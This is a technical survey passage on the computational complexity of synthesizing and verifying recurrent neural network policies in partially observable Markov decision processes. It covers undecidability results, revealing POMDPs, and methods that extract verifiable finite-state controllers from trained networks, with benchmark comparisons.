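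Vlassis and colleagues show that the search is hard even for a controller with no memory and no observations, which chooses its action from the same distribution at every step. The controller must keep its expected cost low, with later costs counting less. In their construction, each action corresponds to a vertex of a graph, and the controller incurs a cost whenever two consecutive actions correspond to the same vertex or to neighbouring vertices. The best strategy is to choose uniformly from a largest set of vertices in which no two are neighbours.

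Suppose a graph has two groups of three vertices, and each vertex's neighbours are the three vertices in the other group. An agent that always picks at random from the same group is penalized only when it repeats a vertex, which happens with probability 1/3. Finding a largest set of vertices in which no two are neighbours is NP-hard in general, and so is finding the best distribution for the agent to pick from.

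The best probabilities can also be irrational. In another construction by Vlassis and colleagues, each action ends the run from exactly one of $n$ possible starting states, and waiting in state $i$ costs $c_i$ per step. For two states with costs 2 and 3 and the discount that their construction prescribes, the best controller chooses the first action with probability

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{10\sqrt2}{\sqrt2+\sqrt3} - 1\right) \approx 0.437.$$

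Deciding whether a target cost is achievable then means comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Nobody knows whether this comparison is in NP, because nobody has shown how many digits it may require. Vlassis and colleagues therefore prove only that, for randomised controllers of a fixed size, deciding whether a target cost is achievable is NP-hard and in PSPACE.

### A fixed number of steps

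If the horizon is fixed, the agent can encounter only finitely many observation sequences, and the problem is again decidable. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete when the policy may use the whole history and the horizon is no larger than the size of the input.

An algorithm can explore the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time. At each point, it tries every action, adds up that action's results over all possible observations, and keeps the best total. The tree is exponentially large, but the algorithm stores only the current branch and a few partial results for each step on it.

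If the action may depend only on the step number, the problem becomes NP-complete. The policy is then a list of actions, which serves as a certificate.

Verifying a ReLU recurrent policy over a fixed horizon is PP-complete under the assumptions on output and probabilities described earlier. Most complexity theorists believe that PP is smaller than PSPACE, so this is probably easier than finding the best policy, although neither task has a known polynomial-time algorithm.

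### Why the problem appears as both "EXPTIME-complete" and "undecidable"

This table lists the versions of the synthesis problem. "Any number of nodes" means that the controller can have any finite size.

| Requirement | Memory allowed | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal with probability above a threshold | Unlimited | Undecidable | Madani and colleagues |
| Reach a goal with probability above a threshold | Any number of nodes | Undecidable | Chatterjee and colleagues |
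| Omega-regular, with probability 1 | Unlimited | Undecidable | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Omega-regular, with probability 1 | Any number of nodes | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Discounted cost below a target | Fixed number of nodes, deterministic | NP-complete | Vlassis and colleagues |
| Discounted cost below a target | Fixed number of nodes, randomised | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Vlassis and colleagues |
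| Total reward above a target over a fixed horizon | Whole history | PSPACE-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |

Carr and colleagues write that directly computing a finite-state controller is "EXPTIME-complete", and later that computing policies for temporal logic requirements is "undecidable". Theorems support both statements, but for different problems. The EXPTIME-completeness result is for finite-state controllers that must succeed with probability 1. When the required probability of success is strictly between 0 and 1, the problem is undecidable, whether or not the memory is finite.

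They look for finite-state controllers that meet requirements such as $P_{\leq 0.1}(\Diamond\,\text{crit})$, which fall under the second case, so their synthesis problem is undecidable in general. Their remark that the problem requires memory of exponential size also needs qualifying. An exponential number of nodes is enough when the requirement must hold with probability 1. For thresholds, no computable function of the POMDP's size bounds the number of nodes, because an algorithm could otherwise decide the problem by searching all controllers up to the bound.

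### Environments that lose less information

No algorithm solves the general problem, so researchers have looked for classes of POMDPs for which one exists. The undecidability proofs rely on an agent that never learns which state the automaton is in, so their encodings can fail if the environment sometimes reveals its state.

Suppose the agent observes the two-state automaton's current state with probability 0.1 after each symbol. The agent can keep choosing 1 until it observes "on", and then stop. It reaches the goal with probability 1 and no longer has to count.

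*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies strongly revealing POMDPs, in which every transition has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the new state. For these POMDPs, synthesizing a policy that meets an omega-regular requirement with probability 1 is decidable, even when policies can use unlimited memory. The algorithm replaces each belief with its support, the set of environment states that have positive probability. This turns the POMDP into a finite model whose states are these supports.

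Replacing the belief with its support generally loses too much information. When the original two-state automaton repeatedly reads 1, both states remain possible, so the support stays the same while the probability of "on" approaches 1. In a revealing POMDP, however, the belief keeps returning to a single known state, and at those points the support determines the belief exactly.

*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from probability 1 to other probabilities, showing how to approximate the best achievable probability of meeting any omega-regular requirement in exponential time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) shows that approximating the best long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete for the same class of POMDPs. It also describes an application to unreliable sensors, each of which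 reports either the exact value or nothing.

Fijalkow and colleagues consider a different class, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state, it will therefore always know it. They prove that, for this class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to any desired precision. A grid belongs to this class if the agent sees its own cell and an obstacle stays in one unknown cell, but not if the obstacle moves at random out of the agent's sight, because the agent can then lose track of it.

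The five-state example belongs to an even simpler class. Its transitions are deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the starting state, and only finitely many beliefs can occur. An algorithm can therefore compute the best probability exactly.

An approximation can show whether a threshold requirement can be met only if the best probability is not too close to the threshold. If an algorithm returns 0.93 with an error of at most 0.01, some policy succeeds with probability above 0.9. A result of 0.905 with the same error would not show whether such a policy exists, and greater precision would never settle the question if the best probability were exactly 0.9.

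The algorithms for revealing POMDPs also require a lot of computation. A POMDP with five states has 31 possible supports, but one with 10,000 states has $2^{10{,}000}-1$, far too many to list. The algorithms may be practical when only a few supports can occur.

### Hard to find, easy to check

A given policy can be easy to verify even though synthesis is undecidable. In the 13-state environment based on Rote's automaton, a computer can quickly find the probability that a controller with 1,000 memory nodes reaches the goal by solving at most 13,000 linear equations. The designer can repeat this calculation for a million controllers, but if they all fail, a larger one may still succeed, and there is no general rule for when to stop searching.

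Synthesis can also be trivial in an environment where verification is undecidable. In the two-state environment from the proof about softmax policies, the action "stop" leads directly to the goal, so a controller that always chooses "stop" succeeds with probability 1. But no algorithm can decide for every recurrent policy with exact arithmetic whether it reaches that goal with probability at least 0.95.

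## What "every method is incomplete" means

Carr and colleagues write that "each method is necessarily incomplete", referring to methods for finding a finite-memory policy that meets a threshold requirement. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because a simple search finds a suitable finite-state controller whenever one exists.

### A search that always finds a controller

The search tries controllers with one memory node, then two, and so on. Each round ends, because the problem is decidable for a fixed number of nodes. The five-state example has two deterministic controllers with one node and 16 with two, so even a search limited to deterministic controllers succeeds after at most 18 checks.

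If no controller is suitable, the search runs forever. Undecidability rules out a method that both finds a suitable controller whenever one exists and reports when none exists. The sentence by Carr and colleagues is correct for methods that must halt on every POMDP.

The search is less useful for deciding whether the success probability can get arbitrarily close to 1. It can find a controller whose success probability exceeds 0.99, then one that exceeds 0.999, but a higher target always remains. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof that this question is undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing.

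Carr and colleagues' method can miss a suitable policy because it stops adding memory at a preset maximum and takes its candidates from a trained network, which may have learned a poor policy. The method is still sound, because a model checker verifies each controller before the method accepts it.

### From undecidability to incompleteness

A verification method takes a given policy and either returns "met", "violated" or "unknown", or runs forever. Suppose a method halts on every recurrent policy that uses exact arithmetic, and is always correct when it returns "met" or "violated". It must return "unknown" for some policies, because otherwise it would decide whether each policy can ever crash, which is impossible.

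There must be infinitely many such policies. If there were finitely many, adding a table with the right answer for each would make the method complete. Such a table would exist even if nobody knew how to fill it in.

No single policy defeats every method, though, since one can always add that policy and its answer to such a table.

Some policies are easy to describe but hard to verify. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A recurrent network with exact arithmetic can test the even numbers one after another and take the unsafe action if it finds an exception. Proving that this policy never takes the unsafe action would prove the conjecture.

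"Complete" also has a weaker meaning in this literature. Hosseini and colleagues call one of their searches complete because every violation it reports is real, although it can return "unknown".

### Why violations are easier to confirm than safety

A verifier can show that a policy is unsafe by finding one run that leads to a crash. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, study whether such a run exists when a feedforward ReLU network controls a physical system. The network has no memory, but it receives the system's new state at every step, so the two together behave like a recurrent network. It is undecidable whether they can reach a bad state, even if the system only stores the network's latest output and the network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

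The problem is nevertheless semi-decidable for a large class of physical systems, meaning that an algorithm halts whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when it is no. The algorithm checks whether a bad state is reachable after zero steps, then after one step, and so on. If the starting state is known exactly, each check is a direct calculation. If only a starting region is known, the algorithm has to process the whole region at once, because the region contains infinitely many states. It can do so because a ReLU network turns a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities into a finite collection of such regions.

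For a recurrent policy in a finite POMDP, checking longer and longer observation sequences will likewise eventually find a crash if one is possible. No procedure can confirm safety in every safe case. If one could, a verifier could run it alongside the search for crashes, and one of the two would eventually stop. The verifier would then decide whether any such policy is safe, which is an undecidable problem.

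This also limits what mathematicians can prove. A computer can list all the proofs that follow from a fixed set of axioms. If every safe policy had a safety proof on that list, and no unsafe policy did, searching the list would confirm safety in exactly the safe cases, which no procedure can do. Any axioms that never prove an unsafe policy safe must therefore leave some safe policies without a safety proof.

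Probability thresholds lead to a similar asymmetry. The probability of having crashed within $k$ steps never falls as $k$ grows. If a policy violates $P_{\leq 0.1}(\Diamond\,\text{crash})$, this probability exceeds 0.1 at some finite $k$, and a calculation up to that step proves the violation. If the probability has stayed below 0.1 at every step checked so far, later steps may still push it above 0.1. When the policy must instead reach a goal with probability above 0.95, a search can confirm that it meets the requirement, but in general can't confirm that it fails.

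The grid task combines the two, because the agent must reach the goal without crashing first, with probability at least 0.95. Suppose a verifier has calculated the probabilities for the first 40 steps:

| Reached the goal | Crashed first | Still moving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1% | 3% | Met |
| 80% | 6% | 14% | Violated |
| 90% | 2% | 8% | Still open |

If the agent is certain to eventually reach the goal or crash, a long enough calculation settles the open case, unless the success probability is exactly 0.95. If the agent can go on forever without doing either, the case may stay open however long the calculation runs.

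### Requirements that no finite run settles

The formula $\Box\Diamond\,\text{goal}$ requires the agent to visit the goal infinitely often, so no finite run can prove or refute it. An agent that has visited the goal a million times may never return, and one that has stayed away for a million steps may still visit it infinitely often later.

Two policies show that this affects every procedure, including those that do more than examine finite runs. In their environment, the agent decides at each step whether to be at the goal or elsewhere. Both policies simulate a computer program while they act:

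- Policy A stays at the goal while the program runs and leaves permanently if it halts. It meets the requirement exactly when the program runs forever.
- Policy B stays elsewhere while the program runs and moves to the goal permanently if it halts. It violates the requirement exactly when the program runs forever.

No procedure can confirm in every case that a program runs forever. Policy A therefore shows that no procedure can confirm every case where a policy meets the requirement, and policy B shows the same for violations.

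A finite search can sometimes find evidence about an infinite run. Hosseini and colleagues look for a run that returns to an earlier pair of environment state and hidden state without having reached the goal. The environment can then repeat that loop forever, which proves, in their setting without probabilities, that the agent may never reach the goal. But some policies never repeat a hidden state, for example because they count their steps, so the search finds no loop even if they never reach the goal.

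In a POMDP, a loop is weaker evidence, because the probability of repeating it forever may be 0. In the five-state example, a controller that flips a coin in $s_1$ can go up and return to $s_1$ any number of times, but it still reaches $s_3$ from $s_1$ with probability 1.

### When complete methods exist

Complete verification methods exist for networks that use fixed-width numbers, because a search has only finitely many hidden states to cover. They also exist for ReLU policies with exact arithmetic if the horizon is fixed. Hosseini and colleagues rewrite the formula as a combination of statements about individual steps, and encode each one with linear inequalities and yes/no variables that record which ReLUs are active. The number of variables grows in proportion to the horizon, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. With 32 ReLUs and ten steps, there are 320 yes/no variables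 and up to $2^{320}$, or about $2 \times 10^{96}$, combinations.

These methods have no polynomial bound on their running time. A polynomial-time method for ReLU policies with fixed-width numbers would imply P = PSPACE. One that decides whether a ReLU policy can crash within a fixed number of steps would imply P = NP, if that number is written in unary. The argument against fast methods therefore assumes that P ≠ PSPACE and P ≠ NP, neither of which has been proved. The unbounded problem with exact arithmetic, however, has been proved undecidable.

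### What a method can give up

Alsmann and Lange suggest that incomplete or even unsound procedures may be practical ways to verify state space models. For recurrent policies, a method can give up any of five things.

| What the method gives up | How it works | What a favourable result means |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verdicts | It computes a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones | The requirement is met (an unfavourable result means only "unknown") |
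| Certainty | It simulates many runs | The requirement is met, with a stated risk of error |
| Running time | It searches every case | The requirement is met, but the search may take too long to finish |
| The horizon | It checks a fixed number of steps | The requirement is met for that many steps |
| The network itself | It verifies a simpler policy instead | The simpler policy meets the requirement |

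Many methods combine several of these. The program by Hosseini and colleagues first computes rough bounds on the reachable states. If the bounds are inconclusive, it switches to an exact solver with a limit of 10,000 seconds. Carr and colleagues extract a finite-state controller from the network and verify the controller, but they point out that the guarantee does not directly carry over to the network.

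More computing time reduces some of these losses by allowing a longer horizon and more simulated runs, which lower the risk of error. But verifying a substitute policy more thoroughly proves nothing about the original network unless someone also proves how closely the two agree.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems rule out a method that is guaranteed to work for every recurrent policy, but a method may still succeed on most of the policies that people train. The proofs use networks with hand-picked weights that simulate counters or check integer programs, and training seems unlikely to produce such networks.

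Hosseini and colleagues provide some evidence that this can happen. They trained three recurrent policies to balance a pole on a moving cart and tried to verify that the pole and cart stay within given limits forever. They tested four limits on the pole's angle:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | Violations found in less than 3 seconds each |
| Two layers of 16 units | Proved to keep the pole balanced forever; each check took less than 12 seconds |
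| One layer of 32 units | Two of the four checks reached the 10,000-second limit |

The second policy shows that a program can quickly prove a requirement for runs of any length, even though the general problem is undecidable. The proofs rely on a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. They apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion, so they do not automatically cover the original equations.

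The last two policies both have 32 recurrent units, so the number of units alone does not predict how hard verification is. All three networks are small, so their results are weak evidence about policies with thousands of units. When a check times out, the user cannot tell whether the policy is unsafe or the proof needs more time.

A complete method for a restricted class gives a stronger guarantee, because the user knows in advance that it will reach a verdict. For synthesis, such a method exists if the policy must have finite memory and meet its requirement with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that this case matters in practice. For example, the designer of a randomised scheduler may want every process to make progress with probability 1. Errors in the estimated probabilities also don't change the answer, as long as the model has the correct set of possible transitions.

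"Trained networks" are not yet a restricted class in this sense. To prove that they are easy to verify, someone would have to identify a property they share and show that it excludes the hard cases. For example, each network might reach only a few thousand different hidden states in its environment. A verifier could confirm this by listing the states, and could then treat each one as a memory node of a finite-state controller.

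## Replacing the network with a finite-state controller

When a network reaches too many hidden states to list, one can group similar states and treat each group as a memory node. The result is a finite-state controller that imitates the network, and a model checker can compute the probability that it meets the requirement. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) automated the grouping in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. In their 2019 work, they had designed the controllers' memory by hand. The 2021 paper by Carr and colleagues extends the method and tests it on larger environments.

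### Learning from a policy that sees the environment state

The method first trains an LSTM network for the finite-state controller to imitate. A model checker computes a good policy for an easier version of the problem, in which the agent can see the environment state. Simulated runs of this policy produce sequences of observations and actions, and the network learns to predict the actions from the observations alone.

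In the five-state example, an agent that sees the environment state goes down from $s_1$ and up from $s_0$ and $s_2$. Carr and colleagues list the three resulting sequences:

- from $s_0$: blue, up, blue, down, $s_3$;
- from $s_1$: blue, down, $s_3$;
- from $s_2$: blue, up, $s_3$.

Two of the three sequences begin with "up", so a network trained on them goes up with probability 0.67 when it first observes "blue". If it then observes "blue" again, it goes down. With the transitions given earlier, this network reaches $s_3$ with probability 7/9, or about 0.78, which is below the required 0.9 even though every training sequence ended in $s_3$. It always succeeds from $s_1$, but from $s_0$ or $s_2$ it fails whenever it goes down first. Going down first is a good choice only for an agent that knows it is in $s_1$.

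The same weakness appears in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a Mars rover can check whether a rock is valuable before drilling. A policy that is given the rocks' values never checks them, so the training data contains no checks. Carr and colleagues had to force the agent to check the closest rock occasionally. In the smallest version, the extracted controller had an expected reward of 16.1, compared with 18.0 for a conventional solver.

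### Turning hidden states into memory nodes

The method groups the hidden states using a quantized bottleneck, which Koul, Fern and Greydanus introduced in 2019. The bottleneck is a small network that compresses the hidden state into $B$ numbers, rounds each to $-1$, 0 or 1, and is trained to reconstruct the original hidden state from the rounded numbers. These rounded numbers form a code. There are at most $3^B$ codes, or 6,561 when $B = 8$, and simulated runs may reach only some of them.

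Each code that occurs in the simulated runs becomes a memory node. At every step of these runs, the method records the current code, the action, the next observation and the next code. In the five-state example, one neuron could assign the code $-1$ to the hidden state after "blue" and the code 1 to the hidden state after "blue, up, blue". The runs would then include a transition from node $-1$ to node 1 with the action "up" and the observation "blue".

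These records form a table with one entry for each combination of node, action and observation. With eight nodes, four actions and 256 observations, the table has 8,192 entries. The method gets the action probabilities by querying the network's softmax layer for each node and observation.

Sometimes the same node, action and observation lead to different codes in different runs. This can happen only because the network keeps its full hidden state, so two hidden states with the same code can develop differently. Carr and colleagues mention that the controller could then choose the next node at random, with probabilities estimated from the runs. They decided against this because it requires extra simulation, and because additional memory nodes can have a similar effect.

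### More memory or more training

A model checker then verifies the controller on the POMDP. If the controller misses the requirement, the same calculation shows where the trouble lies, because it gives the probability of success for every pair of environment state and memory node. The method collects the critical pairs, from which success is too unlikely, and examines how the controller chooses its actions there. For a distribution $\mu$ over the actions, it calculates the entropy

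$$H(\mu) = -\sum_{a \in A} \mu(a)\,\log_{|A|}\mu(a),$$

which is 0 if one action is certain and 1 if all actions are equally likely.

If the average entropy over the critical pairs exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, the method treats the choices as arbitrary and trains the network further. If the average is below the threshold, the controller's choices are decisive but wrong, so the method adds a bottleneck neuron to give the controller more memory.

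The one-node controller that always goes up illustrates the second case. Its critical pairs combine the single node with $s_0$ and $s_1$, and its entropy is 0. The method therefore adds memory, which allows the two-node controller that succeeds with probability 1.

The network that goes up with probability 0.67 leads to the opposite decision, because the entropy of this choice is 0.92. More sequences of the same kind would not help, since two thirds of them would still begin with "up", so the method also changes the policy that produces them. A linear program assigns the same distribution over actions to all environment states with the same observation, maximizing the lowest chance of success among those states. New runs start from the critical pairs. Carr and colleagues say that this local change does not solve the whole problem but is likely to produce better training data.

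### Results on the grid

The main experiments use the grid task with one moving obstacle. Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds of improvement on each grid, with limits of 12 GB of memory and 100,000 seconds. They compared the results with those of PRISM-POMDP, a tool that searches for a policy without a neural network.

| Grid | Success probability of extracted controller | Time | PRISM-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
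| 3 × 3 | 0.80 | 123 s | 0.84 in 74 s |
| 4 × 4 | 0.92 | 160 s | 0.93 in 1,035 s |
| 5 × 5 | 0.95 | 312 s | Out of memory |
| 10 × 10 | 0.85 | 2,561 s | Out of memory |
| 20 × 20 | 0.98 | 8,173 s | Out of memory |
| 30 × 30 | 0.97 | 61,350 s | Out of memory |
| 40 × 40 | None | Time-out | Out of memory |

On the 4 × 4 grid, PRISM-POMDP returned only a range for the best probability, a range whose lower end is 0.93. On the 3 × 3 grid, the controller's 0.80 is about 5% below PRISM-POMDP's result, so Carr and colleagues' claim that their controllers are within 2% of the optimum does not hold for every problem they tested.

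On the ten-by-ten grid, the controller does not meet the 0.95 requirement. In 2020, Carr and colleagues reported 0.90 for this grid, which is also too low. Neither result shows whether another policy could do better.

On the 5 × 5 grid, training took 206 of the 312 seconds, extraction took 80, and verification took only 2.2. Building and checking the induced Markov chain takes a larger share of the time on larger grids, and is the main reason the 40 × 40 grid timed out. The paper lists the 30 × 30 problem with about 4 million states, although the positions of the agent and the obstacle alone give only 810,000.

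The networks for the 20 × 20 and 30 × 30 grids were trained on runs from a 10 × 10 grid, which has the same observations and actions. The guarantee still holds in full because the model checker evaluated the extracted controllers on the full-sized grids.

Adding memory nodes improved the controllers, but the gains were small beyond six to eight nodes. On the 4 × 4 grid, two nodes worked about as well as eight.

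The method also handles requirements to repeat something forever. In one task, an agent whose moves sometimes slip sideways has to keep travelling between two locations without ever hitting an obstacle. On a 5 × 5 grid, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.89. This rose to 0.91 when the training runs came from the product of the POMDP and the formula's automaton, so that the demonstrations reflected how much of the task the agent had completed. PRISM-POMDP reached 0.93 and took less time than either version.

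### What the guarantee covers

As Carr and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers the controller and does not directly carry over to the network.

This gap does no harm if the designer deploys the controller, because the network was then used only to find a candidate. The controller also looks up its next node in a table, so rounding errors cannot build up in its memory as they can in a recurrent network.

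If the designer deploys the network instead of the controller, the system in use is unverified. The network may perform better because it has more memory, or it may fail in situations that the controller handles well.

Verifying the controller can give a misleading result about the network. For example, the policy from the halting-problem proof crashes only if its first seven observations are exactly the right ones, which happens with probability 1 in 78,125. If someone extracts a controller from 10,000 simulated runs, there is about an 88% chance that none of those runs contains the crash. A one-node controller that always chooses "continue" then matches every recorded action, and a model checker will correctly prove that this controller never crashes, even though the original network can.

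### Situations that the simulated runs missed

Simulation can also leave entries in the transition table empty. In the five-state example, the network almost always goes down after "blue, up, blue", but its softmax layer still gives "up" a tiny probability. From $s_1$, going up leads to another "blue". If this never happens in the simulated runs, the table does not specify the next memory node. Carr and colleagues do not say how their method fills such entries.

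The guarantee still holds if the method assigns any valid memory node to each missing transition before model checking and the deployed controller uses the same assignments. The model checker then includes these transitions in its calculation. Counting every missing transition as a failure is also safe, and gives a lower bound on the probability of success. Omitting the missing transitions and rescaling the remaining probabilities is unsafe, because the result would describe a controller that never encounters them.

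Filling the table does not make the controller resemble the network in these situations, because the method has no record of what the network would do next. The network's action probabilities may also be unreliable there. Carr and colleagues interpret high entropy in these probabilities as a sign that the network is extrapolating to inputs it was not trained on. However, their entropy test covers only the critical pairs, so it can miss a difference between the controller and the network in a situation that the controller handles successfully.

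### Lexpop

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) change both the training and the extraction in Lexpop, a more recent system presented in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train an LSTM policy by trial and error, using 256 simulated copies of the environment at once. Because the network doesn't imitate a policy that sees the environment state, it can learn when to gather information.

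Lexpop offers two extraction methods. Both use more than a million recorded steps and rely only on the network's observations and actions, not its hidden state.

The first method, Alergia, arranges the recorded runs in a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges tree nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the actions that follow them. The merged nodes become the controller's memory. If the network behaves exactly like some finite-state controller, the method finds an equivalent one in the limit of infinite data. Finite data doesn't guarantee this, and the user cannot easily control the controller's size.

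The second method trains another network to predict the recorded actions, but limits its memory to $k$ nodes, where the user chooses $k$. Hudák and colleagues call it a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network, or SIG. The network computes a score for each possible next node, and the finished controller chooses a node at random according to these scores. A random choice of this kind does not allow the small, gradual adjustments that neural network training needs. During training, the method therefore uses a vector of weights instead:

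$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big((p+g)/\tau\big).$$

Here $p$ contains the scores, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during training. If $p+g$ is $(2,1,0)$, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the first weight is above 0.9999, which is almost the same as choosing the first node.

After training, the method runs the SIG network once for every combination of memory node and observation, so the table has no gaps. Entries for combinations absent from the recorded runs are still extrapolated. In the benchmark with the most observations, three nodes and 158,000 observations give 474,000 combinations.

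Hudák and colleagues tested Lexpop on seven POMDPs and compared it with SAYNT, a solver that combines searches over beliefs and finite-state controllers. Each method had about 30 minutes. The following are average probabilities of reaching a goal in the three largest of the environments where the aim was to maximise it.

| Benchmark | Environment states | SAYNT | Lexpop network, simulated | Alergia controller, verified | SIG controller, verified |
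|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Lexpop's controllers also did better than SAYNT's on two network problems, but worse on a rock-collecting problem and slightly worse on a maze. Hudák and colleagues could not run the method of Carr and colleagues, so they could not compare it directly with Lexpop.

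All SIG controllers in these tests had only three nodes, and the Alergia controllers averaged between four and 20. The LSTM layer has 32 units and carries 64 numbers from one step to the next. At 32 bits each, these numbers allow $2^{2048}$ memory states, yet controllers with three nodes achieved similar results. This suggests that the trained policies used little of their memory on these problems, or that the problems required little, but it does not prove that the networks themselves are easy to verify.

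The drone benchmark shows why the choice between controller and network can matter. Suppose the table's figures came from one network and its controller, and the requirement was a success probability of at least 0.6. The network would appear to meet the requirement in simulation, but this would not be a proof. The model checker would prove that the controller fails to meet it.

### Environments with uncertain probabilities

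The guarantees for these controllers assume that the designer knows every transition probability. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact probabilities with intervals. In its aircraft example, the probability that the pilot responds lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the controller has to keep the expected cost low for every value in that range.

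The method first chooses exact probabilities from the intervals, computes an approximate policy for the resulting POMDP, trains a recurrent network to imitate that policy and extracts a controller from the network. It then looks for probabilities within the intervals that make this controller perform especially badly and uses them in the next round. Over many rounds, the network therefore trains on environments in which earlier controllers did badly.

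To extract a controller, the method groups the network's hidden states with a bottleneck or a standard clustering algorithm. It then runs the network from one representative hidden state in each group on every possible observation. This fills every entry in the controller's transition table, but other hidden states in a group may transition to a different group than the representative does on the same observation.

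The worst-case expected cost $V(s,n)$ from environment state $s$ and memory node $n$ satisfies

$$V(s,n) = C(s,n) + \sup_P \sum_{s',n'} P(s',n')\,V(s',n'),$$

where $C(s,n)$ is the expected cost of the next action and $P$ ranges over the next-step probabilities that the intervals allow. Solving these equations gives a sound upper bound on the controller's cost. The bound may be higher than necessary, because the calculation can assume different environment probabilities for different memory nodes.

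For example, suppose a robot slips with a probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and reaches the same place equally often in node 1 and node 2. In node 1, slipping costs 10; in node 2, not slipping costs 10. For any single value of $q$, the expected cost is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10q + \tfrac12 \cdot 10(1-q) = 5.$$

The worst-case calculation uses 0.4 in node 1 and 0.1 in node 2, which gives an upper bound of 6.5 on the cost. The controller is therefore safe to use if a cost of 6.5 is acceptable. If 6.5 is too high, the controller may still be acceptable, because its actual cost may be lower than the bound.

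Galesloot and colleagues compared their method with sequential convex programming, which optimises a controller whose size and structure the user fixes in advance. On the aircraft problem, their method achieved a median worst-case cost of 103.9 with up to nine nodes, compared with 116.0 for sequential convex programming with three. Their method also did better on one grid problem and about as well on another. On a third, which rewards gathering information, it did clearly worse, with a cost of 47.8 compared with 31.6. The policy it imitates largely ignores the value of information, as does the policy imitated in Carr and colleagues' method.

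Hudák and colleagues consider a related kind of uncertainty, in which the environment is one of a finite list of POMDPs. They also extract a controller, find the POMDP in which it performs worst and add that POMDP to the training. Their largest list contains 12,000 POMDPs. In both cases, the worst-case guarantee applies to the controller, not the network.

### How far the controller and the network disagree

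Neither paper bounds how often the controller and the network choose different actions. Hudák and colleagues compare the network's average result in simulation with the controller's verified result, but two policies can achieve the same result with different actions. In the five-state example, always going up and always going down both succeed with probability 1/3 but never choose the same action.

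The SIG method minimises the difference between predicted and recorded actions only on average over the recorded steps. Galesloot and colleagues plot the bottleneck's training loss, which measures how well it reconstructs hidden states. A small error in the hidden state can still change the action if the network is close to a decision boundary, so a low loss does not prove that the policies agree. Galesloot and colleagues warn that faulty extraction can make the worst-case value uninformative, and they call the best way to extract a controller an open problem.

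Hudák and colleagues traced one cause of the gap to the controller's limited memory. On a problem with 7,056 possible environments, the gap between the network's and the controller's results grew as the network improved. They then trained a version of the SIG network with continuous memory instead of a limited number of nodes, and its results matched the original network's, so the imitation training had not caused the gap.

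A guarantee could carry over to the network if someone proved a strong enough bound on the disagreement. Suppose that after every observation sequence, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of actions differ by at most $\varepsilon$. One can then simulate the policies together so that, as long as they have made the same choices, they choose the same next action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For any requirement $\psi$ that the first $T$ actions settle, this gives

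$$\big|P_{\text{network}}(\psi) - P_{\text{controller}}(\psi)\big| \leq 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \leq T\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 40 actions, the difference is at most 0.04. If the controller succeeds with probability 0.99, the network then succeeds with probability at least 0.95. But after 1,000 actions, the same $\varepsilon$ allows a difference of up to 0.63, so the bound is of little use for long runs.

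Proving that $\varepsilon$ holds for every observation sequence, including those that never occurred in simulation, is hard because it is again a verification problem for the recurrent network. In the integer-programming example, the network chooses the same actions as an always-continue controller for the first $d$ steps exactly when the program has no solution, so checking such agreement is coNP-hard. For runs of any length with exact arithmetic, the policy from the halting-problem proof agrees with that controller exactly when the machine runs forever. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent policy and every finite-state controller, whether the two always choose the same actions.

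## Unrolling the network and bounding its hidden states

If the designer deploys the network itself, the proof has to cover the network's hidden states. Marzari and colleagues call a hidden state feasible if some possible history of observations and actions leads to it. In their formulation, the verifier is given a recurrent policy, a current observation and a set of unsafe outputs, and must decide whether the policy produces an unsafe output from any feasible hidden state.

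Testing one hidden state takes a single evaluation of the network, but determining which hidden states are feasible is hard. Marzari and colleagues point out that describing the unsafe ones exactly is at least as hard as #P-hard counting problems. With exact arithmetic and histories of any length, the task is undecidable, as the halting-problem example shows. Practical methods therefore limit history length or replace the feasible hidden states with a larger set that is easier to describe.

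### Copying the network once per step

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) limits the length of the observation sequence and unrolls the recurrent network into a feedforward one with a copy of the network for each step. The first copy reads the first observation and passes its hidden state to the second copy, which also reads the second observation, and so on. The copies have the same weights, so the unrolled network computes exactly what the recurrent network computes on a sequence of that length.

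The verifier then writes the network, the environment and the negation of the requirement as one set of constraints. Any solution to these constraints describes a run that violates the requirement. If no solution exists, the policy meets the requirement for that number of steps.

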